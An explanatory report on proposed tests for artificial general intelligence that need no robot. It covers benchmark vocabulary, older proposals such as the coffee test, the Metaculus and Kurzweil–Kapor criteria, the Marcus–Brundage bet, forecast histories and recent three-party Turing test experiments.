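# Tests for Artificial General Intelligence That Need No Robot, and the Human Standard They Are Scored Against

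## What it means to test for general intelligence without a robot

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper to describe systems that could take over nearly any operation that had needed a human mind. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 and suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Definitions have since multiplied, and they set different standards. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated individuals often have.

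There is no test for artificial general intelligence that the whole field accepts, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) acknowledges. The paper comes from the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal. There are plenty of proposed tests, though, and many need only a computer.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of very hard expert questions and is scored by the percentage answered correctly. A battery is a set of different tests that one system must take, with a rule for combining the results. Burnell and colleagues propose one that covers ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition.

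A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test the AI takes. If 200 adults take a memory test and their median score is 31 out of 40, then 31 is a baseline. The reference population is the group against which an AI's score is ranked, and proposals differ a good deal on who should be in it. Burnell and colleagues propose adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scale ranks systems against skilled adults.

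Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has read an old bar exam and its answer key can reproduce the answers without working them out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a high score on a standardised exam does not distinguish recall of training data from flexible ability.

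A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If three models score 98, 99 and 99 per cent, the differences may be noise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but saturated within months, and records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. It can change a score greatly, so a score is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, using the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

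Last comes the percentile, which people easily confuse with a percentage. The percentile of a score *x* is

100 × F(*x*), where F(*x*) is the share of the reference population scoring below *x*.

Suppose ten adults take an easy test of 100 questions and score 88, 91, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100. A machine that scores 90 beats one of the ten, so it is at the 10th percentile. It would need a perfect score to reach the 90th. The same ten people then take a very hard test and score 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 28 and 55. A machine that scores 30 on this test beats nine of them, so it is at the 90th percentile.

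The choice of people to compare a machine with therefore affects whether it reaches the "90th percentile", but not whether it gets "90% of answers correct", which depends on the questions. If ten specialists replace the ten adults on the hard test, the machine still has 30 correct answers, but its percentile may drop to zero.

### The older proposals

Researchers proposed tests for general intelligence decades before any system could attempt them. The AGI Society lists seven and credits the list to a survey presented at AGI-20, the 2020 AGI conference.

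| Proposal | What the machine has to do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing test) | Converse in text so that a judge cannot tell it from a person | No |
| Lovelace test | Keep producing things its designers cannot explain | No |
| Psychometric testing | Take batteries of ability tests like those psychologists give people | No |
| Piaget-MacGyver room | Pass any test an examiner can build from a known stock of ingredients | Depends on the ingredients |
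| Wozniak coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Yes |
| Robot student test | Take courses as a student and pass them | In the original form |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | For many jobs |

The list's attribution looks doubtful. The Society links to Efimov's chapter *Post-turing Methodology* (2020), which criticises the Turing test at length and mentions the Lovelace test once, but never mentions the coffee, robot student or employment tests. McPherson's short review *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) is a closer match. It covers the Lovelace test, the Piaget-MacGyver room, coffee-making and Nilsson's test. The list is still a fair inventory of the tests people had thought of by 2020.

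McPherson was unimpressed by most of these tests, arguing that a one-off task that a machine either passes or fails cannot rank two systems of similar ability or show a small improvement, and that success at one task is weak evidence of success at any other. The first complaint applies less well to Nilsson's employment test, which measures the percentage of jobs a machine can do. McPherson preferred benchmarks with numerical scores and tasks that the system's builders have not seen in advance.

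### Why many proposers leave the body out

These tests leave out robots partly because people who lose the use of their limbs do not lose their intelligence, so a test of the mind can reasonably ignore physical skill. *A Definition of AGI* takes this view and focuses on "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that a system could score 95% on the paper's cognitive measures and still be unable to control a limb or find its way around a building. On this view, physical skill matters for robotics and needs its own assessment.

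The other reasons for testing without a robot are practical. Each run of the coffee test needs a robot, a willing householder, a kitchen the robot has never seen and someone to watch. A developer can run a software test overnight, repeat it the next day on a rival system under identical conditions, and give the files to an outsider who doubts the result. McPherson argues for automated benchmarks on similar grounds, since human judges cost money and are slower by orders of magnitude, and a second panel may disagree with the first. But these are objections to human judges rather than to robots, so they apply equally to a conversation test, which needs no robot.

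A milder version appears in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They proposed to "finesse" unsolved problems such as vision and fine motor control in some test scenarios, so that work on the rest could go ahead. In their school scenario, an AI attends a real high-school class as an avatar on a big screen. If software cannot yet recognise the speech and gestures in the room, hidden human staff do it instead and pass the AI a symbolic description. Adams and colleagues postponed the problem of the body without claiming it was irrelevant, and they kept the coffee test on their list.

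Mitchell gives a less flattering account. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. But tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, an observation first described in 1988 and known as Moravec's paradox. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs. Mitchell says common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world, requiring first the mastery of cognitive tasks and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. If that history is right, some of the narrowing was a response to what the technology could do, and the principle used to justify it came later.

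### The coffee test and the case for a body

The best-known physical test comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A participant in the Tennessee workshop turned the remark into a written test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* sets out the test, and Adams and colleagues later published it in nearly the same words.

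The robot starts at the front door. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, and go in once invited. It then finds the kitchen, locates the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. The householder has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

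The proposer considers this hard because the robot has to discover what the problems are before solving them, whereas an ordinary robotics problem is already defined. The proposer also argued that cheating makes no economic sense, because hand-coding every coffee machine and every kitchen would cost far more than building a coffee maker into the robot. The only sensible way to pass, on this argument, is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. The human standard is modest, since a 10-year-old with perhaps a week of practice in different homes should be able to pass almost anywhere.

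A test like that makes the restriction to cognitive tasks look arbitrary, as several critics have said. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call the exclusion of physical tasks from Levels of AGI "unexplained", and find it odd because physical tasks are no harder to turn into a definite test than cognitive ones. They consider ranking the mental above the physical a value judgement that affects which machines people build. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to the definition of AGI given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. They say it seems to exclude locomotion even though the intelligence is supposed to be general.

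Both criticisms are valid, but they weaken the case for software tests less than they might seem to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that a physical task is easy to specify; the coffee test can be described in a paragraph. But running it a few hundred times is expensive, and the practical case for software tests rests on that expense. Goldfeder and colleagues think human intelligence is itself specialised, and they want the field to drop AGI as a goal, not to add robots to its tests. A proposer can answer them by stating the restriction openly, though this still uses the word "general" slightly too broadly.

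Efimov's deeper objection concerns the origin of the habit. He sorts tests along two axes, verbal or non-verbal and virtual or physical, and finds that most of those devised before 2008 are both verbal and virtual. He traces this to Alan Turing, who in 1948 recommended five fields for machine intelligence, all based on symbols: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Turing worried that learning languages might depend too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible. Efimov concluded that machines built for one quadrant could not work in another. This is partly outdated, since a single model can now converse, operate a computer and play unfamiliar games, but the barrier he described between the virtual and the physical still matters here.

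*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out the embodiment thesis, which holds that a body's physical limits, its energy expenditure and its coupling of sensing to movement are part of intelligence itself. The paper rates this thesis as more contested than some other proposed requirements and settles on a moderate form, in which bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. The moderate form can be tested at least partly without a robot, because if a bodiless system lacks something cognitive, the gap ought to show up somewhere, perhaps in reasoning about space or about how objects behave. In the stronger form, a system without a body fails by definition, so no score on a screen-based test could count against the thesis.

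Some authors now take a middle position. In Levels of AGI, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the separate term "physical AGI" for systems that act effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies, and that pick up new skills without a redesign for each task. The line between cognitive and physical ability is still unclear. Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their cognitive taxonomy, alongside control of a mouse and keyboard, and one list of requirements on the forecasting site Metaculus includes assembling a model car. Passing software tests alone can support the claim that a system matches people at cognitive work, but not the claim that it could grease a car, as Minsky predicted.

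### Five kinds of test and the choices behind them

A test can keep much of the coffee test's appeal without using a robot. Adams and colleagues also proposed a contest in video games that the system's developers had never seen, in which the system gets only the picture, the sound and the controller. It has to work out by experiment what the game is about, much as the robot has to work out the kitchen. Learning unfamiliar games is one of the five kinds of robot-free test most relevant to this report.

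Another kind of test is conversation with judges who try to identify the machine. A third is standardised exams. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence suggested giving machines the tests that schoolchildren take, according to another article in Scientific American. The same article describes a rival "Construction Challenge" for perception and physical action. A fourth kind is programming contests, which set problems that a computer can mark automatically. The last is ordinary work on a computer, which comes closest to Nilsson's idea of testing machines on jobs.

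The designer of such a test must decide which people the machine should match. A typical adult, an adult who plays chess and a professional programmer are very different standards, and the percentile formula doesn't specify which to use.

Burnell and colleagues also want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. They give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure a system's ability to search if it could use the internet. Yet they also want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge the drawback that crediting a system for its tools is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator.

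The remaining choice is how to combine results, and it matters because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above most people at some tasks and below them at others. Take a system that stands at the 99th percentile in four abilities and the 20th in a fifth. Its average is about 83, which sounds comfortably superhuman to a careless reader and would clear a threshold of 50 with ease. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. Within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, a system's score is its worst result on any battery in that family:

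score in family *f* = the lowest of its scores on the batteries for *f*.

The system reaches a level only if it clears that level's threshold in every family. If the threshold is 50 in each family, the same jagged system fails.

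## Lists of tests used to settle forecasts and bets

Anyone who forecasts or bets on when AGI will arrive needs a definition that other people can check afterwards. Forecasters and bettors usually use a short list of tests, all of which one system has to pass. This is a strict standard, because a high score on one test cannot make up for failing another. The two best-known lists come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* notes that people often cite these forecasts when they discuss how fast AI is advancing.

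### The four tests in the 2020 question

A user named Anthony opened the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the full wording but lacks the word "weakly". The candidate must be a single software system that meets four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

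One criterion is a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest whose silver medal was reserved for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. No program ever won it, and the contest last ran in 2019. A Metaculus forecast, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. The words "of the type" mean that a similarly rigorous text conversation can still meet the criterion although the contest has ended, but they don't specify how rigorous it must be.

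The system must also answer at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas correctly. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The vase would not fit in the box because it was too wide", "it" is the vase, but if "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" is the box. Grammar doesn't determine which is meant, so the reader has to know something about vases and boxes. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an example in the early 1970s. Under Anthony's question, the set can be Winogrande, a much larger collection of such problems, or any comparable set on which people score 90% or more.

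With two possible answers, guessing alone gets about half of them right, which makes the bar lower than it looks. If a system knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2,

which reaches 0.9 when *k* is 0.8.

The next test is the mathematics section of the SAT, an exam many American students take when applying to university. The system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 was a score of 600. It works from images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers may train it on other mathematics problems if these are arguably distinct from the SAT.

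The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player explores an underground maze of traps, keys and locked doors. The system gets only the picture and the standard controls. It must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The game is hard for software that learns by trial and error, because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

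### The "unified" rule and who settles disputes

A developer could pass all these tests by bundling a chatbot with an exam solver and a game player. To prevent that, the question requires a "unified" system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays. Metaculus adds that this requirement is meant to exclude a set of sub-systems "cobbled together" for the individual tasks, and is not really a demand for introspection.

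In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, considered three of the four tests passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass every test, so results from three different models do not satisfy it even for those three tests. This requirement is probably not much of an obstacle, since a recent model can presumably handle the pronouns in Winograd schemas at least as well as GPT-3 did, but someone still has to test one system on all four.

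The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system directly, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can do it all. If people disagree, the question's author picks two AI experts, and the three of them decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the judges decide much later.

Accepting a developer's word that it has built AGI saves a lot of testing, but the developer may have something to gain from the announcement. One user of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, had a similar worry about the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*. The user refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom the user considered biased.

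### Barnett's stricter list, with and without the car

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a harder question, which opened on 23 August 2020 according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria have changed since then and now mention a "circa-2021" model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an older version in full, which also has four tests for a single unified system.

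The conversation test is much tougher than the Loebner type. It is a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the computer. The wording is slightly inconsistent, because the system must pass "reliably" but a single demonstration is enough.

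The physical test is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use any actuators that suit the job, but it has to work autonomously. One success is enough here too.

For knowledge, Barnett chose the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that is usually called MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. The older version requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average. A system that scores 95% in 50 subjects and 55% in the other seven averages just over 90%, so it would meet the average but fail the 75% floor. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* similarly proposes judging a system by its worst result. But the copy of the live question that Longterm Wiki stored on 26 February 2026 requires only the 90% average. Removing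 the floor made the test easier for a system whose abilities are uneven. There can be good reasons to remove it, since a system that answers correctly could still score below 75% in a subject whose answer key contains many mistakes.

The last test uses APPS, a set of programming problems from Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. The system needs 90% "top-1 strict accuracy" on the problems rated interview level. Strict accuracy gives credit only for a program that passes every one of a problem's checks. "Top-1" means that the system submits one answer and cannot generate many programs and keep the best.

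Without the model car, Barnett's list consists of a long conversation, an exam and a set of short programming problems, all of which can run on a computer. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* also drops the robotics test, but is meant to be stronger than the rest of the list. The remaining tests are demanding, but only the conversation can show whether the system learns something new, and only if a judge thinks to try it. Assembling an unfamiliar kit takes planning and correcting mistakes over a long job as well as manual skill, so removing the car removes a test of those abilities too.

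The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly filled that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* gives the wording of its question on "advanced AI", which drops the car task and restores Montezuma's Revenge.

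| | Weakly general AI | Barnett's question | XPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the Loebner silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% average on MMLU (at first also 75% in every subject) | "High competency" across diverse fields |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% on APPS interview problems | "High competency" on APPS interview problems |
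| Learning a game | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours | None | Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours or less |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a model car | None |

Hadshar ranks the XPT list as harder than the weakly general question and easier than Barnett's, because it contains some but not all of Barnett's criteria. This ranking is probably right in practice, but it does not follow from the wording alone. The XPT list also includes a game that Barnett's lacks, so a system could in principle meet all of Barnett's criteria and still fail the XPT list.

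### Mixed units and a doubtful human standard

These lists mix several kinds of pass mark. The SAT uses a percentile, while Winograd schemas, MMLU and APPS use the percentage of correct answers. The game and car tasks must be completed, and the Turing test depends on a verdict. A system has to pass every test, so the results don't need to be converted to a common unit. But the mix makes it hard to see how far each pass mark is from ordinary human ability.

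The standard for the Winograd test is close to normal human performance, since the question accepts only sets on which people score 90% or more. A typical college-educated person seems unlikely to reach the 75th percentile on the SAT "easily", especially years after their last algebra lesson. Three-quarters of the students who take the exam score below that level, and many of them go on to get degrees. The claim that such a person could easily pass the Montezuma's Revenge test may well be true, but the question gives no measurement of how many rooms ordinary people find in 100 hours.

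Barnett's question uses the looser phrase "completable by at least some humans". This is reasonable for each test taken separately, since good programmers can solve interview problems and hobbyists build model cars. But it is doubtful that any one person could pass all the tests, so the machine is held to a standard closer to the combined ability of a group. Averaging 90% over 57 subjects, for example, means near-mastery of law, medicine, physics and much else.

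Both Metaculus lists appear in a catalogue of AGI definitions that a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong compiled in 2022, hoping to give people standard labels for what they meant. The compiler was dissatisfied with nearly all the entries because the vast majority of people would fail them, and wanted a test that most people could pass. Someone replied that "general" may describe humanity as a whole rather than any individual, in which case a test that no single person can pass is legitimate. Both positions are coherent, but they lead to very different pass marks. The wording of Anthony's question suggests the standard is an individual person, while its SAT test suggests one who is above average.

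### Passing without being general, and the reverse

The "unified" rule excludes a bundle of separate programs, but a developer could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. That single network would seem to meet the rule, because it would handle all three and could talk about what it was doing, but it might still be poor at everything else.

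People who defend the list reply that nobody seems to have done this, and that the rule also includes the words "a single system applicable to many problems". The first reply does little to show that nobody could do it in future. The second gives a judge some grounds for rejecting a narrowly trained model, but not a clear rule. The Turing test is a better defence than either, because a judge can ask about anything, including a puzzle invented that morning, and would soon notice a model that knows only SAT problems and pronouns. This defence depends heavily on how hard the judges try, so the vague Loebner standard is a weakness.

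The limit of ten SAT exams causes a different problem. Developers of large models gather text from much of the web, where old exams and practice papers circulate, and they publish little about what they keep. Even a company that tried to comply would struggle to prove that its training data contained fewer than ten exams. If the limit exists only to prevent memorisation, an exam written after the model's training would serve just as well, but the text specifies an exam from about 2015 to 2020. Someone would therefore have to train a model on carefully filtered data, or the judges would have to read the clause generously. Mollick's decision to credit GPT-4 with the SAT depends on a generous reading.

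A judge can also exploit a model's rules. If asked how to make a chemical weapon, a commercial chatbot will probably refuse in stiff language that no ordinary person would use. That ends the test by revealing the model, though the refusal arguably reflects company policy rather than a lack of ability. A human participant wouldn't supply the recipe either, but would more likely say "no idea, why are you asking?" A developer could train a model to refuse in that style without making it less safe. But the Metaculus questions require a system that passes, so they stay open until someone builds and enters one.

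This means the lists can be late as well as early. A system might do most office work and leave both questions unresolved because nobody had bothered with an old Atari game or a model car. A comment on Manifold makes the point that a year without a qualifying attempt does not show that the systems of that year would have failed. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which a single system could first pass each test, and later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones, then the whole list falls at

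*T* = the latest of *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and *T*₄,

plus however long it takes someone to run the tests. A forecast for the list is then largely a forecast for its slowest item. On Mollick's count, the date of "weakly general AI" has become the date on which somebody gets a general model through Montezuma's Revenge.

The opposite complaint is that a pass would prove too little. A commenter on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that one system could solve all four tasks and still be unable to automate all human work. Most of the tests are short. An SAT section takes about an hour and a programming problem not much longer, so they provide little evidence of whether a system can complete a project that takes several weeks. The game and the model car are partial exceptions. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, even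 Barnett's list had a 76% chance of being judged too weak, but only seven people had traded in that market, so the figure provides very little evidence.

### A yearly event with undisclosed tasks

In 2022 Metaculus was "strongly considering" an annual event to test the most general AI systems it could get hold of. It argued that developers can optimise for any fixed test unless someone restricts what goes into their systems. At an annual event, the organisers could change the tasks each time without revealing them beforehand. They took the idea from François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks and uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

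The organisers also wanted a numerical score rather than a yes-or-no result. Their ideal benchmark would rank more general systems above less general ones and be sensitive enough to distinguish between the weakly general systems of 2022. It would also support year-long forecasting questions, so that forecasters would learn quickly whether they were good at forecasting. These aims overlap with McPherson's preference for numerical scores and unseen tasks.

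One reader had a weakly held worry that a well-publicised contest might speed up AI capabilities, because people are good at making numbers go up. At least three other people working at or associated with the research group Rethink Priorities shared this worry. Metaculus called the concern valid and said that it should not go ahead before considering the consequences carefully and hearing from disinterested parties.

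Hidden tasks would address most of the tuning objection. They would also make scores harder to compare across years, because a rise could come from better systems or easier tasks. The organisers could address this by also giving each year's tasks to a sample of people, or by secretly repeating some tasks. Either would add to the cost, and repeated tasks would have to stay secret even after a company's model had been tested on them.

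### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet at odds of 10 to 1. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI can do at least eight of ten tasks taken from two of Marcus's earlier essays.

Some of Marcus and Brundage's tasks resemble everyday professional work, such as writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications, or legal briefs without invented cases. Another task is to understand a film well enough to discuss it. A harder one is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Three tasks are much harder still: producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

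Several readers objected that these three tasks have little to do with ordinary human intelligence, since hardly anyone can do them. The machine must pass eight tasks, so it can fail at no more than two. A system that managed the other seven but none of these three would lose, so Brundage needs at least one achievement that very few people ever match. That is fair enough for a bet about rapid progress, but it is too hard as a test for AGI in the sense of ordinary human ability, and a negative result at the end of 2027 would not show that AGI was absent.

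One reader also pointed out that the terms did not deal with repeatability, so a single lucky brief might count. Another observed that 10,000 lines of Prolog can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol. A third thought that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, might manage the scientific task, though under the Metaculus rule it would have to do the other tasks as well. When asked about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion and that "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side, could be an excellent answer. This discretion makes the tasks more natural but also makes the result easier to dispute.

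### What the forecasts say now

As of the second half of 2026, neither Metaculus question had resolved. The median forecast at that time was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For Barnett's list, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, according to a comment on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*. Hadshar records the values for October 2022, and stored copies show some later ones, including the March 2026 figure in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

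| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The gap between the two questions' forecast dates shrank from about twelve years to about three, almost entirely because the harder question's date moved earlier. The date for the weakly general question has barely moved since 2022, although AI systems have improved enormously. When Manifold opened its market, it noted a forecast of 18 October 2025, and that day passed without a resolution. The lack of movement is roughly what one would expect if the outcome now depends on a neglected game and an unprovable claim about training data.

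The XPT figures suggest that the choice of forecasters can matter more than the choice of list. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for the XPT list, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, while the experts' median was 2046. On the same day, Metaculus users expected AI to pass Barnett's list, which is supposed to be harder, by 2040. The XPT forecasters stopped updating a month before ChatGPT came out, and the Metaculus median for Barnett's list is now earlier than 2035, the start of the superforecasters' interval.

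Hadshar also reports a survey the institute ran after the tournament. Superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters who answered had forecast 2060 for the four-test list. Hadshar acknowledges that their answers were not very consistent, but the gap is large, and they evidently thought a machine could pass all four tests decades before it could replace most workers. Metaculus forecasts are harder to interpret, since some users may be forecasting the written criteria and others their own idea of AGI.

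By 2022, Barnett had called the four-part list out of date and pointed people to a newer question that relies on a single test. In that test, AI experts talk with the machine for at least two hours, and the judges and human participants all try to expose it. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a pass was 10 May 2029.

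## Conversation with judges who try to expose the machine

The single test that Barnett came to prefer descends from a parlour game. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game played by a man, a woman, and an interrogator in another room who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks questions and then says which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, so if asked about his hair he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator and probably does best by telling the truth. The man and woman type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

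Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?" The pass mark is therefore the human players' success rate. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, the machine has to do so in 40% too, and testers have to run the game with human players first to find that figure.

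Turing famously predicted that by about 2000 machines would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. Many people still treated it as the pass mark, so that a program needed to fool 30% of its judges. At an event in 2014, 33% of the judges took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human, and the organiser announced that it had passed. Goostman was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its bad grammar and limited knowledge easier to excuse.

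In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a BBC discussion recorded in January 1952, Turing replaced the single interrogator of his original test with a jury. The jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes it is dealing with a man instead of a machine. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* gives the background to the discussion.

### The Loebner Prize and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

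Hugh Loebner's annual contest began with an easier version of Turing's imitation game. For the first contest, in 1991, the organisers used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. Each program had to converse on only one topic, chosen by its entrant, and judges had time for only a few questions. From 1995 judges could talk about anything, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes with each pair of a program and a person. A $100,000 grand prize, which nobody ever won, also required the program to understand pictures and sound.

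Critics of Loebner's contest complained that its hurried, unqualified judges rewarded evasive tricks. Minsky thought so little of the contest that he offered a "prize" to anyone who could stop it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a much tougher version in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three human "foils" by text, spending two hours with each candidate. Each trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, and all the candidates may invent their life stories.

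To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

These rules are hard even on a perfect imitator. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from a person at all, and that they recognise real people as human two times in three. The chance that at least two of the three judges vote for the computer is then

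3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27, or about 74%.

The computer also needs to finish in the upper half of the ranking. Its chance of doing so is better than even because ties count in its favour, but bad luck could easily make it fail a single trial. The published rules let a committee decide how to combine the results of several trials, and that decision could matter as much as the computer's ability. In late 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, still gave Kurzweil an 85% chance.

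### Jones and Bergen's three-party trials

Large language models made it worthwhile to run the game as an experiment. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a two-party version in which each participant chatted with one partner for five minutes and then judged whether the partner was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The title slightly overstates the result, since people seemed more human than GPT-4 on average. The two-party design is also weak because a trusting judge can call every partner human.

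Turing's three-party game removes that option. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, knowing that exactly one was human. The paper first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

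Each game was limited to five minutes and each message to 300 characters. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator chose after about four replies from each side.

Some models received only a short prompt with background information and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a control, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators were guessing, they would choose ELIZA as the human about half the time.

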